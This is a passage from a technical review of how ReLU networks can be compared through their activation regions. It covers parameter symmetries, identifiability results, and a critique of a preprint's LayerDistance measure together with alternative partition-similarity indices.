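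For networks with one hidden layer, this example is largely a coincidence, since its two neurons share a boundary and cancel exactly. Ramakrishnan proves that parameter settings without hidden symmetries are dense among such networks, meaning that every setting has some of them arbitrarily close by. Apart from redundancies that also occur with other activation functions, all hidden symmetries of these networks come from the identity ρ(t) − ρ(−t) = t, which also explains the identity family.

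With two hidden layers, a boundary can move freely without any exact cancellation. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, study this case (their count of three includes the output layer). Consider

h(x, y) = ρ(ρ(x) − ρ(y) − 1).

The outer neuron can be active only where x is above 1. The first-layer neuron with pre-activation x switches at x = 0, where the outer neuron is off, so this boundary is hidden. We can move it by adding t to the neuron's bias and subtracting t from the outer neuron's bias:

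ρ(ρ(x + t) − ρ(y) − 1 − t).

This is the same function for every t ≥ −1, so the hidden boundary can lie at x = 1 or anywhere to the left of it. The boundary can also turn. For example, the network ρ(ρ(x − y) − ρ(−y) − 1) computes h too, but its first-layer boundaries are the diagonal y = x and the x-axis. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that when the first layer is no wider than the input, turning is possible for generic parameters only if the second layer has a single neuron. With more neurons in the second layer, the boundary can still move sideways as long as all of them hide it.

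A second-layer neuron hides a first-layer neuron's boundary if its weight from that neuron is positive and its other weights and its bias are zero or negative. If none of these numbers is zero, small changes preserve their signs, so hidden boundaries occur on open sets of parameters.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues also prove a result in favour of comparing partitions. It applies to two generic networks that have the same architecture, with two hidden layers, at least two inputs and at least two first-layer neurons. If both compute the same function, they share every first-layer boundary that contains a point where a second-layer neuron is active. Two such networks that compute the same function have the same partition if every first-layer boundary contains such a point.

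Without genericity, it may be impossible to tell from the function which layer a breakpoint comes from. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* gives the example min(0, max(y − x + 1, −y)), whose breakpoints form three rays from the point (1, 0). For each ray, there is a network with two hidden layers in which that ray comes from the first layer and the other two come from the second. In one of these networks, the first-layer boundaries are the two axes, and in another they are the lines x + y = 0 and x − y = 1.

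For generic networks, the bends determine the order of the layers. The same paper proves that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons per hidden layer has an open set of parameters whose functions no shallower generic network can compute, whatever its width. The two-layer ramp has only one input, so this result does not cover it.

### How many parameter settings are identifiable

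Parameters are identifiable if the network's function determines them up to reordering and positive scaling of neurons. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* proves that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has a non-empty open set of identifiable parameters. Earlier results required that the layers be at least as wide as the input, or that no layer be wider than the one before it, and some proved uniqueness only among generic parameters. The new theorem proves uniqueness among all parameters of the same architecture.

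This determines the functional dimension, the largest number of independent directions in which small parameter changes can alter the function. For all these architectures, it equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron removes one dimension because of its free scaling factor. Reordering neurons does not reduce the dimension, because there are only finitely many orders. A network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 64 neurons and ten outputs has 59,210 parameters and 192 hidden neurons, so its functional dimension is 59,018.

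"Most" in the paper's title refers to architectures, not parameter settings. An open set has positive volume, but that volume may be tiny, and the paper leaves its size as an open question. The proof constructs the set explicitly. Within a bounded part of the input space, the first-layer boundaries are nearly parallel and do not cross one another, and each boundary in the next layer crosses all of them. The construction then repeats inside one of the resulting regions. The proof gives no evidence that training produces networks like these.

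Many of the same architectures also have open sets of parameters that are not identifiable, even though no smaller network inside the architecture computes the same function. This can happen, for example, when a neuron in the last hidden layer is active at every input, so that it passes on its pre-activation unchanged. If we raise its bias by δ and lower each output bias by δ times the corresponding outgoing weight, the function stays the same. But removing any hidden neuron from the architecture lowers the functional dimension by at least three, while the free bias lowers it by only one, so a smaller network cannot compute most of the functions in this family.

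The paper's construction uses two always-active neurons. A 2 × 2 matrix can mix them, and the output weights can undo the mixing, which gives two free directions beyond scaling. The paper does not count the two bias shifts, which bring the total to four. With four, its dimension argument no longer covers the narrowest architectures, but it does if the construction uses one always-active neuron instead of two.

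For generic networks with two hidden layers, at least two neurons in the first and no more of them than inputs, Gegenfurtner and colleagues give a complete test that uses only signs. Write the incoming weights and the bias of each second-layer neuron as a row. The parameters are not identifiable exactly when at least one of the following holds:

- A row is entirely negative, so its neuron is always off.
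- A row is entirely positive, so its neuron is always active.
- All the rows are positive in the same weight column and negative everywhere else, so the layer hides a boundary.

The two-neuron layer in the example above, with rows (2, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 2), passes the test, so the whole network is identifiable when the output weights are generic. The test also leads to a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two such networks compute the same function. Stargalla and colleagues proved that this problem is coNP-complete for two hidden layers, but the two results are consistent because theirs also covers non-generic networks and networks with wide first layers.

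Gegenfurtner and colleagues derive bounds on the identifiable share of parameter space, measured in a ball around zero. Every sign pattern takes up an equal part of the ball, so one can also count the patterns and get the exact share. With n₁ neurons in the first hidden layer and n₂ in the second, it is

(1 − 2^(−n₁))^(n₂) − n₁ · 2^(−n₂(n₁ + 1)).

For two layers of two neurons, the share is 34/64, or 53 per cent. For two layers of ten, it is 99 per cent. With ten neurons in the first layer and 1,000 in the second, it falls to 38 per cent, because one of the 1,000 rows is likely to be all positive or all negative.

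The last term of the formula is the share of parameter settings with a hidden boundary, which is about 3 per cent for two layers of two neurons and less than 10⁻³¹ for two layers of ten. The other failures, neurons that are always on or always off, leave every boundary in place. So comparing partitions is less affected by hidden symmetries than comparing weights, as the following table shows.

| Change that preserves the function | Boundaries | Neurons' active sets |
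|---|---|---|
| Shifting the bias of an always-active neuron | Same | Same |
| Changing the weights of a neuron that stays off | Same | Same |
| Flipping all three neurons, from p to q | Same | Replaced by their complements |
| Changing c in the identity family | Moved | Changed |
| Moving a hidden boundary | Moved | Changed |

A deeper network can fail to be identifiable even when each pair of neighbouring layers is. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct an example with three hidden layers in which the first two together are identifiable, and so are the last two, but all three together are not.

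### A complete set of rules for rewriting networks

Zhang and Bölcskei describe all the ways two networks can compute the same function, even when their architectures differ. They use Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any truth value between 0 and 1. Its "or" is the truncated sum min(1, x + y), its "and" is max(0, x + y − 1), and its "not" is 1 − x. A ReLU network can compute each of these. Conversely, a network corresponds to a formula in this logic if its weights and biases are integers and its output stays between 0 and 1.

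If two formulas have the same truth values, applying the axioms of the logic a finite number of times can turn one into the other. Zhang and Bölcskei extend this result to networks by showing that two networks that satisfy a non-degeneracy condition compute the same function on the unit cube (all inputs between 0 and 1) exactly when such a sequence of steps turns one into the other. Rational weights need additional axioms for division, and real weights need axioms for multiplication by a number.

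Some axioms only reorder neurons or simplify the network, while others change several layers at once. One of the latter is the rule that the truncated sum of three numbers does not depend on which two we add first. Written with ReLUs, it becomes

1 − ρ(ρ(1 − x − y) − z) = 1 − ρ(ρ(1 − y − z) − x).

On the unit cube, both sides equal min(1, x + y + z). The inner neuron on the left switches at the plane x + y = 1, and the one on the right switches at y + z = 1. Neither plane creates a kink in the output within the cube, so this is another pair of networks that compute the same function but have different partitions.

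The domain also matters for this theory. Between 0 and 1, the inner neuron of the two-layer ramp never switches off, so Zhang and Bölcskei regard the extra layer as redundant. On [−1, 2], the same neuron switches off at x = 1.

The theorem guarantees that a sequence of steps connects any two equivalent networks, but it does not measure similarity. If two networks are not equivalent, no sequence connects them, even if they differ only slightly.

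### Evidence from trained networks

Rolnick and Körding tested whether they could recover networks from their outputs alone. Their algorithm queries the network along long random lines and searches for points where the slope changes. It fits a hyperplane to the boundary around each point, then checks whether the slope also changes far away on the same hyperplane. If it does, the boundary belongs to the first layer. For the next layer, the algorithm follows the remaining boundaries from one bend to the next and calculates the weights as described above.

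Rolnick and Körding trained some of the networks on MNIST and others to memorise arbitrary labels for 1,000 random points in ten dimensions. They varied the width of the first layer and gave every other hidden layer ten neurons. The algorithm recovered the first layer very accurately in networks with two, three and four hidden layers, and the number of queries grew in proportion to the layer's width. They recovered the second layer only in networks with two hidden layers, where the algorithm sometimes missed a small fraction of that layer's weights. They attribute the missed weights to boundaries that do not intersect, or barely do.

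So the first-layer boundaries of these small networks could still be recovered after training. The experiments are much weaker evidence that the function determines every weight of a trained network, because recovery stopped at the second layer and was sometimes incomplete there. The method also fails if the outputs contain added noise, and it does not handle pooling layers, which combine neighbouring values in image networks.

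The sign test would be easy to run on a trained network with two hidden layers, as long as the first is no wider than the input. But the test concerns the function on the whole input space. A neuron that switches somewhere in the space of all 784-pixel inputs may stay on, or stay off, for every image of a digit. On a restricted set of inputs, even networks with identifiable parameters can have the same outputs as quite different networks. For example, the ramp and the single neuron ρ(x) agree at every input up to 1.

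## Pairing neurons by where they are active

Two separately trained networks almost never have identical partitions, so a comparison needs to measure how much they differ. Kutomanov's preprint does this using the active sets of individual neurons. The method pairs the neurons in a layer of one network with those in the same layer of the other, measures how much the active sets in each pair overlap, and averages the results to get LayerDistance, which lies between 0 and 1.

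### From weights to one number

The method first scales every hidden neuron's weight vector to length 1. This affects the score only from the second layer on, where the inputs are activations with their own scale.

A first-layer neuron is active on a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Half-spaces have infinite volume, so Kutomanov cuts them off at the edges of a bounded box that covers the inputs of interest. If two neurons have the active sets A and B inside the box, the Jaccard distance between them is

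d(A, B) = 1 − volume(A ∩ B) / volume(A ∪ B).

The fraction on the right is the Jaccard index. The distance is 0 if the sets coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. On the interval [−1, 2], for example, ρ(x) is active above 0 and ρ(x − 0.1) is active above 0.1. These sets overlap on a length of 1.9 out of a combined length of 2, so their distance is 0.05.

Computing the volume of a general polyhedron is #P-hard, so exact volumes are infeasible when there are many inputs. The method instead replaces the box with a finite sample of points. Each neuron gets a signature, a string with a 1 for each sample point where the neuron is active and a 0 for each of the others. The Jaccard index becomes the number of points where both neurons are active, divided by the number where at least one is.

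Kutomanov uses a bound from Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory, a branch of statistical learning theory, to decide how many points to sample. The aim is to have 99 per cent confidence that, for every neuron in the layer, the estimated share of inputs on which it is active is within 5 percentage points of the true share. For a layer of 2,048 neurons with 512 inputs, the bound gives 2,054,825 points. This is far more than necessary, because the bound covers every possible half-space and the 2,048 neurons are already fixed. If the sample is independent of the training data, applying a simpler bound, Hoeffding's inequality, to each neuron gives the same guarantee with about 2,600 points.

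Neither bound is very informative about Jaccard distances between neurons that are rarely active. If two neurons are each active on 4 per cent of the box, an error of 5 percentage points is larger than either neuron's active set.

At two million points per signature, comparing every pair of neurons in such a layer takes roughly 8 × 10¹² steps. Kutomanov shortens the signatures with MinHash, a technique from the 1990s for finding similar documents. MinHash puts the sample points in a random order and records, for each neuron, the position in that order of the first point at which the neuron is active. This position is the neuron's hash.

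Suppose there are six sample points and the shuffle puts them in the order 2, 4, 1, 5, 6, 3. A neuron that is active at points 1, 4 and 5 has the hash 2, because it is off at point 2 and point 4 comes second. A neuron that is active at points 4, 5 and 6 has the same hash. Points 2 and 3 don't affect whether the hashes agree, since both neurons are off there. Among the other four points, each is equally likely to come first in a random shuffle. The hashes agree if that first point is 4 or 5, where both neurons are active, and differ if it is 1 or 6, where only one is. They therefore agree with probability 2/4, which is the Jaccard index of the two signatures. The same argument works for any two sets, because the hashes agree exactly when the earliest point of the union lies in the intersection.

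One shuffle shows only whether two hashes agree, so the method uses K independent shuffles and estimates the distance as the share of hashes that disagree. For a true distance of 0.5 and 512 hashes, the standard error is about 0.02. Kutomanov also proves a bound on how often hashing ranks two distances correctly. By this bound, 738 hashes are enough to correctly rank two distances that differ by 0.1 with 95 per cent probability. With 512 hashes, the guarantee holds only for differences of 0.12 or more.

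The next step is to pair the neurons. For the ramp and the shifted ramp, the distances on [−1, 2] are:

| | ρ(x − 0.1) | ρ(x − 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| ρ(x) | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| ρ(x − 1) | 0.47 | 0.10 |

Here the best pairing is obvious, but two layers of 32 neurons allow 32! pairings, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the pairing with the smallest total distance in about n³ steps for n neurons. It uses the fact that every pairing takes exactly one entry from each row and each column, so subtracting a constant from a whole row lowers every pairing's total by the same amount and doesn't change which pairing is best. If we subtract the smallest entry from each row of the table, the rows become (0, 0.50) and (0.37, 0). The zeros pair off all the neurons, and no entry is negative, so no other pairing can have a smaller total. In larger tables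 the zeros may not pair off all the neurons at first, and the algorithm then adjusts rows and columns further until they do.

LayerDistance is the mean distance over the chosen pairs. Before pairing, the method discards neurons that are on or off at every sample point and keeps only one neuron from each group with the same signature. If the layers then differ in size, the extra neurons in the larger layer stay unpaired and are left out of the mean.

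### Which properties of a distance survive

The exact Jaccard distance is a metric. It is symmetric, it is zero only when two sets differ by a set of volume zero, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

The hashed version is still symmetric, and identical signatures still have distance zero. But different signatures can also have distance zero if all K of their hashes agree. Kutomanov gives the probability of this as the Jaccard index raised to the power K. With 100 hashes, the probability is about 0.00003 for an index of 0.9 and more than a third for an index of 0.99. With 512 hashes and an index of 0.99, it is about 0.006.

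The triangle inequality also holds for any particular set of hashes, provided all neurons share the same shuffles, which they must for their hashes to be comparable. The preprint is wrong to say that it can fail. If neurons A and C disagree on a hash, B must disagree with at least one of them on that hash. The number of disagreements between A and C is therefore at most the number between A and B plus the number between B and C.

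The average over pairs satisfies the triangle inequality for layers of equal size, because we can follow the pairing from the first layer to the second and then to the third. The inequality can fail for layers of different sizes. For example, the single neuron ρ(x) has LayerDistance 0 from the ramp's hidden layer, because it matches one of the ramp's neurons perfectly and the other stays unpaired. ρ(x − 1) also has LayerDistance 0 from that layer for the same reason, but ρ(x) and ρ(x − 1) are 0.5 apart.

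Kutomanov intends the measure for networks with the same architecture, but the problem remains even then. We can give both single-neuron networks the same width as the ramp by adding ρ(x − 3) to each. The added neuron is off everywhere on [−1, 2], so the method discards it and the three scores stay at 0, 0 and 0.5.

### Scores for the small networks

With one input, the volumes are lengths, so the scores are easy to work out by hand. I₀ switches at 0 and I₀.₅ at −0.5.

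| Networks compared on [−1, 2] | Distances within the pairs | LayerDistance | Largest gap between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and −R | 0 and 0 | 0 | 2 |
| R and S | 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
| I₀ and I₀.₅ | 0.20 and 0.50 | 0.35 | 0 |

LayerDistance ranks the three pairs in the opposite order to the differences between their outputs. The ramp and the negative ramp have the same hidden neurons, so they score as identical, although their outputs are 2 apart from x = 1 onwards. The two members of the identity family compute the same function but get the worst score. In I₀.₅ the right-hand neuron is active on a length of 2.5 and shares 2 of it with its partner in I₀, which gives a score of 0.2. The left-hand neuron is active on a length of 0.5, against 1 for its partner, which gives 0.5. If the boundary moves from 0 to 0.5 instead of −0.5, the output is still x and the score is 0.29.

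The two-layer ramp has one neuron in each hidden layer, so its architecture differs from the ramp's, but we can still calculate the distance between their layers. Its first neuron is active below 1 and overlaps with the ramp's neuron ρ(x) on a third of their union, so the distance between these layers is 0.67. Its second neuron is active everywhere above 0 in the interval, exactly where ρ(x) is active, so that layer's distance from the ramp's is 0. The two networks have equal outputs, but whether they look alike depends on which layer of the two-layer ramp we compare.

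These networks are deliberately extreme cases. The preprint calls LayerDistance a measure of functional similarity, though it does not claim that the score equals the gap between outputs. That description is accurate only if trained networks with similar outputs also tend to have similar active sets.

### The ellipse experiment

Kutomanov tested the method on one pair of networks. Each had two inputs, one hidden layer of 32 ReLU neurons and a single output, and was trained for 20 epochs to classify points as inside or outside the ellipse x²/9 + y²/16 = 1. The data were 16,000 points spread evenly over a square of side 20 around the origin, with 80 per cent used for training and the rest for testing. Kutomanov later used the same 16,000 points as the sample for the signatures.

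Both networks reached an accuracy of about 0.99. The ellipse has an area of 12π, about 9 per cent of the square, so a program that always answers "outside" would score about 0.91. The networks made about a tenth as many errors as that program would, so they had learned the shape. Since each is wrong on about 1 per cent of the points, they can disagree on at most about 2 per cent.

LayerDistance was 0.1696 with 512 hashes per neuron and 0.1560 with exact Jaccard distances. The hashed distances differed from the exact ones by 0.0136 on average over all 1,024 possible pairs of neurons. Kutomanov also lists the 32 chosen pairs and their distances for each version, but the means of these lists do not match the reported scores.

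| | 512 hashes | Exact distances |
|---|---|---|
| LayerDistance as reported | 0.1696 | 0.1560 |
| Mean of the 32 listed distances | 0.180 | 0.183 |

LayerDistance is defined as the mean of the listed distances, so the two rows should be equal. The gaps of 0.01 in one column and 0.027 in the other are too large to come from rounding. The scores and the lists may come from different training runs, but the preprint does not explain the mismatch. The mismatch does not affect the conclusion about hashing, since 28 of the 32 pairs are the same in both lists and the other four neurons only swap partners.

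The distances in the exact list vary widely around their mean. Half of the pairs have distances of 0.10 or less, and nine are below 0.05. Two pairs have distances above 0.8, so the neurons in each have almost nothing in common. Kutomanov acknowledges that averaging can hide such differences, and that the score does not weight neurons by how much they contribute.

### How low is 0.17?

The score of 0.1696 is hard to interpret without knowing what two untrained networks, or two networks trained on different tasks, would score, and the preprint reports neither. Kutomanov calls it "a relatively high degree of functional similarity" because the scale runs from 0 to 1. But even two layers of unrelated neurons would score below 1, because the Hungarian algorithm picks the pairing with the most overlap, and with 32 neurons on each side some will overlap by chance.

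A simple case gives an idea of the answer. Take two half-planes whose boundaries both pass through the centre of a disc, and let θ be the angle between the directions they face. Measured as angles around the centre, their overlap is π − θ and their union is π + θ, so

d = 1 − (π − θ)/(π + θ) = 2θ/(π + θ).

Now suppose each layer consists of 32 such half-planes facing in evenly spaced directions, with one layer rotated by any angle relative to the other. Neighbouring directions are 11.25 degrees apart, so every neuron has a partner in the other layer within about 5.6 degrees. The distance is then at most 2/33, or about 0.06, even though the two layers are unrelated.

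Trained neurons are not so evenly spaced. If the 32 directions in each layer are independent and random, partners are about 20 degrees apart on average, by the standard large-sample approximation for matching points on a circle. The formula then gives a LayerDistance of about 0.2 or slightly less. An untrained pair in this experiment may well have had a similar distance, because Keras, the software library that Kutomanov used, sets all biases to zero by default before training, so every boundary starts out passing through the centre of the square.

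By this standard, a score between 0.16 and 0.18 is hardly better than chance. The comparison is rough, because training moves the boundaries away from the centre, and neurons that differ in offset as well as direction are harder to match. Chance pairs of that kind would have higher distances, so 0.17 might reflect something that both networks learned. Scoring a few dozen pairs of untrained or unrelated networks would settle the question and take very little compute.

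The chance level also depends on the number of input dimensions. The formula for d holds for half-spaces through the centre of a ball in any number of dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their distance is then close to 2/3, and even the best of 32 candidates is not much closer, so a score of 0.17 would be remarkable. The chance level depends on how often the neurons are active too. Two neurons that are each active on 90 per cent of the inputs, independently of one another, have a distance of only 0.18, while two that are each active on 10 per cent have a distance of 0.95. Using a threshold for "similar" on another layer or task therefore requires measuring the chance level again.

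### Boxes, sides and deeper layers

One limitation Kutomanov lists is that the sample may miss inputs on which the networks behave differently. The choice of box alone can change the score a great deal. On [−1, 2], the ramp and the shifted ramp score 0.075. If the interval ends at 11, the active sets are much longer, so the mismatch of 0.1 counts for less and the score falls to about 0.01. If it ends at 1.11, the neuron ρ(x − 1.1) is active only on the last 0.01, and the score rises to 0.50. If it ends at 1.1, that neuron is never active, so the method discards it and the score is 0.09.

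None of these changes affects the networks, so a score is meaningful only together with its box. A box based on real data is better than a convenient square. In the ellipse experiment, more than 90 per cent of the sample lies outside the ellipse, so the score mostly reflects how the neurons divide the area around it.

The Jaccard distance also treats the two sides of a boundary as unrelated. The neurons ρ(x) and ρ(−x) switch at the same point but have a distance of 1, the largest possible. Ramakrishnan's equivalent networks p and q have the same problem, because their neurons are active on opposite sides of the same boundaries. On the square from −4 to 4 in both inputs, their LayerDistance is 0.59, and it is that low only because the algorithm pairs neurons with different boundaries. Counting a set and its complement as equal would reduce the distance between p and q to 0, but it would do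 the same for ρ(x) and ρ(−x), which are different functions.

The score also does not use the output weights, which the partition does not determine. Kutomanov lists the lack of weighting as a limitation but proposes no remedy. Multiplying each pair's distance by the size of the neurons' outgoing weights would give less influence to neurons that barely affect the output. The total would still be zero for the ramp and the negative ramp, because every distance is zero.

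The preprint does not discuss a further difficulty, which affects every layer after the first. Kutomanov defines a neuron's active set in the input space of its own layer. For a second-layer neuron, the coordinates of this space are the first-layer activations, whose order is arbitrary and differs between networks. In terms of the first-layer activations h₁ and h₂, the earlier example neuron with pre-activation 2ρ(x) + ρ(y) − 1 is active where 2h₁ + h₂ > 1. If we swap the two first-layer neurons, the network computes the same function, but the condition becomes h₁ + 2h₂ > 1. On the unit square, the intersection of the two active sets has area 2/3 and their union has area 5/6, so their distance is 0.2. The method was meant to remove the effect of reordering, but it would give a distance of 0.2 between a network and a reordered copy of itself.

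The remedy is to run both networks on the same original inputs and record where each deeper neuron is active. Each neuron's active set then lies in the shared input space, and reordering or rescaling earlier layers does not change it. The set's boundary can bend, so it is no longer a half-space and the sample-size calculation needs revising, but signatures, hashes and pairing work as before. The ellipse experiment involved only a first layer, where the problem does not arise.

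Kutomanov also notes that the method covers only fully connected ReLU layers. Convolutional layers, attention and other activation functions would need a new definition of the active set. Because each score compares two snapshots, following a network through training requires recomputing the signatures at every step.

### Earlier attempts to match neurons across seeds

Long before this preprint, researchers had asked whether separately trained networks develop the same neurons. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) compared image classifiers with the same architecture but different random initial weights (different "seeds"). They represented each neuron by its activations over a set of validation images, so the comparison depended on how strongly a neuron responds as well as whether it is active. Two groups of neurons, one from each network, match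 if each neuron's list of activations is within a relative error ε of a weighted sum of the other group's lists.

For two single neurons to match, one list of activations must be almost a multiple of the other. The neurons ρ(x) and ρ(x − 0.1) match on [−1, 2] for ε = 0.05, since the angle between their activations is only 2.5 degrees. In most convolutional layers of the VGG and ResNet architectures, however, Wang and colleagues found that very few neurons belonged to any match, and in deep networks almost none did. More neurons belonged to matches in layers close to the input or output, but the matching groups were large. Almost no single neuron or small group had a counterpart. A 2016 study by Li and others was somewhat more encouraging. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, the study found that different networks shared some core features, but rarer features had no equivalent.

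This is compatible with the many close pairs in the ellipse experiment. Close matches are easy to find with two inputs and 32 neurons, while deep convolutional layers can differ in far more ways. Requiring two neurons to be active on the same inputs is also weaker than requiring their activation strengths to match. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the networks had learned different things or the measure was poor.

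In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), Godfrey, Brown and colleagues determined, for several activation functions, which linear maps one can apply before the activation and undo after it. For ReLU, these are the trivial symmetries. They then used stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and trains only a connecting map between them. If two networks differ only by trivial symmetries, a connecting map that reorders and rescales neurons can fully preserve accuracy.

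The test used 32 pairs of small convolutional networks with different seeds, each about 91 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10. When the connecting map could only reorder and rescale neurons, stitching reduced accuracy by less than about 10 percentage points at most layers. A map that could also mix neurons freely did clearly better. Godfrey and colleagues conclude, in agreement with the earlier studies, that the neurons of one network are not simply a reordering of another's. But the modest loss suggests that one-to-one pairing preserves much of what the later layers use. Stitching has an advantage over LayerDistance here because it checks whether the rest of the network can still use the paired neurons.

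Godfrey and colleagues also adapted two existing measures of representational similarity to ReLU networks. One, centred kernel alignment (CKA), needs no pairing of neurons. It computes how similar each network's activations are for every two inputs, then compares these similarities between the networks. In its usual linear form, the similarity of two inputs with activations u and v is the sum of the products u₁v₁, u₂v₂ and so on. Rotating the activations leaves this sum unchanged, even though a rotation mixes the neurons and does not commute with ReLU. The adapted version takes the largest of the products instead of their sum. Reordering the neurons does not affect the maximum, but a general rotation does. Rescaling a single neuron can change which product is largest, so the activations need a common scale first.

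The other measure adapts the Procrustes distance, which finds the rotation that best aligns two sets of activations and measures the remaining difference. The ReLU version allows only reordering and positive scaling. Like LayerDistance, it uses the best pairing of neurons, but it also compares how strongly they activate, so it can distinguish two neurons that are active on the same inputs but respond to them differently. Neither measure uses output weights, so both treat the ramp and the negative ramp as the same.

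## Comparing whole partitions without pairing neurons

LayerDistance depends on pairing neurons, which is awkward when two networks differ in width or depth. But a partition sorts inputs into groups, and statisticians can compare two groupings without matching their groups. Two common measures for this are the Rand index and variation of information.

The Rand index is the probability that two networks agree on whether two random inputs share a region. The ramp R divides [−1, 2] into three intervals of length 1, so two random inputs share a region with probability 1/3. The shifted ramp S has intervals of length 1.1, 1 and 0.9, so the probability is (1.21 + 1 + 0.81)/9 ≈ 0.336. The common refinement, which has all four breakpoints, has intervals of length 1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, so the inputs share a region in both networks with probability 2.64/9 ≈ 0.293. The networks disagree when the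 inputs share a region in only one of them, which has probability (0.333 − 0.293) + (0.336 − 0.293) ≈ 0.082. The Rand index is therefore 0.918.

Variation of information measures how uncertain an input's region in one network remains once we know its region in the other, and adds up both directions:

VI(A, B) = H(A | B) + H(B | A).

H is the entropy, measured in nats. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If an input lies between 0 and 1, the middle region of R, it has a one-tenth chance of being in the first region of S and a nine-tenths chance of being in the second. The remaining uncertainty is therefore −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 ≈ 0.325. It is the same between 1 and 2, and zero below 0, so the average is 0.217. The average uncertainty about the region of R, given the region of S, is 0.220, so the total is 0.44 nats.

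| Networks compared on [−1, 2] | Rand index | Variation of information | Largest gap between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and −R | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| R and the two-layer ramp | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R and S | 0.918 | 0.44 | 0.1 |
| I₀ and I₀.₅ | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0 |

Both measures score the two-layer ramp as equivalent to R, whereas LayerDistance gave 0.67 or 0 depending on the layer. They also give Ramakrishnan's networks p and q a perfect score, because neither measure depends on which side of a boundary is active. For the same reason, they cannot distinguish ρ(x) from ρ(−x). They don't depend on output weights either, so R and −R still count as identical. The last row compares activation regions, whose boundary lies at 0 in I₀ and at −0.5 in I₀.₅. If we compared linear regions instead, I₀ and I₀.₅ would score 1 and 0, since each network has only one linear region.

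The Rand index also needs a chance level for comparison, because two unrelated partitions with the same region sizes as R and S would score 0.55. The adjusted Rand index sets chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1, and R and S score 0.82 on it. The adjustment matters more as the number of regions grows, because most pairs of inputs then fall in different regions in any partition, and even two unrelated partitions into 4,000 equal regions have a Rand index of 0.9995.

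### When every input has a region to itself

With hundreds of input dimensions, nobody can measure the regions' volumes, so we have to compare the partitions on a sample of inputs. But Sattelberg and colleagues report that even in a network with a single hidden layer, fewer than 1 per cent of MNIST images share a region with another image. If no two sampled inputs share a region in either network, the networks look identical by the Rand index and variation of information, whatever they learned. The Rand index is 1 because both networks separate every pair of inputs. Variation of information is 0 because knowing an input's region in one network identifies the input, and therefore its region in the other. The adjusted Rand index becomes 0/0, which is undefined.

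Image classifiers often place almost every image in its own region. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, define a redundancy ratio, (n − m)/n, for n inputs that fall into m regions. The ratio was close to zero for nearly all the networks they trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including several standard convolutional architectures. An activation pattern can therefore serve as a hash code, a short string that stands for a larger object, because it is almost unique to each image.

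There were two exceptions. In very narrow networks with one hidden layer, nearly all MNIST images shared regions. The ratio was also above 0.8 for random points from a ball of radius 1, even in networks that separated the real images. He et al. suggest that training shrinks the regions near the data but not those far away. Scale may be part of the explanation. An MNIST image with pixel values between 0 and 1 typically lies about nine units from the origin, so the random points are much closer together than the images. The two indices could give informative scores on such points, but only about inputs the networks were not trained to handle.

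Both indices work better on a two-dimensional slice, where thousands of sample points can fall into each region. None of the papers cited here uses either index to compare the regions of two ReLU networks.

### Counting the neurons that differ

The indices fail on images because they record only whether two inputs share a region, not how far apart their regions are. The Hamming distance between activation patterns is more informative because it counts the neurons active at one input and inactive at the other. He et al. found that these distances reflect the images' classes. When they labelled MNIST images by the classes of the nearest patterns, accuracy was 98.6 to 99.5 per cent for five convolutional networks.

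To compare two networks, we choose a sample of inputs, calculate the Hamming distance between every two of them in each network, and correlate the two tables. Take R and S with the inputs −0.5, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.5:

| Pair of inputs | Distance in R | Distance in S |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 and 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.05 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 and 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
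| 0.5 and 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

The correlation is only 0.42 because the sample includes 0.05, which lies in one of the two short intervals where the patterns differ. Over all pairs of inputs in [−1, 2], it is 0.89. It is 0.44 for I₀ and I₀.₅, and 1 for R and either −R or the two-layer ramp.

Each row of the table is a pair of inputs, so the neurons of one network don't have to correspond to those of the other. The networks can also differ in depth and width. Width changes the size of the counts, but multiplying all of a network's counts by the same factor doesn't change the correlation. CKA, which Godfrey and colleagues adapted to ReLU networks, also compares tables of similarities between inputs, but it computes them from the strength of the activations. Both methods measure what Klabunde and colleagues call representational similarity.

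A high correlation does not show that two networks learned the same thing. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2026) considers a randomly initialised network with one hidden layer. The expected share of neurons whose state differs between two inputs is φ/π, where φ is the angle between the inputs after each gets an extra coordinate for the bias, and does not depend on the random weights. With 1,000 neurons, the actual share has a standard deviation of at most 0.016. If the expected shares vary between pairs of inputs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the shares from two untrained networks with different seeds will correlate at about 0.98.

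Training can also raise the correlation simply because both networks learn to give similar patterns to images of the same class. Their tables will then match on which pairs of images share a class, even if they match on little else. Comparing only pairs of images within a class would remove this effect, and scoring a few pairs of untrained networks would show how much of the remaining correlation comes from the inputs themselves.

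A brief literature search found no study that correlates the Hamming tables of two networks, which is weak evidence that none exists. Published work uses the distances within a single network. *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks* (2020) penalises the Hamming distance between the activation patterns of an input and slightly altered copies of it, so that fewer regions surround each input. *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) pushes the patterns of different images apart. It flips some digits of each pattern at random and trains the network so that the image is still recognisable from the damaged pattern.

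### What the distance means geometrically

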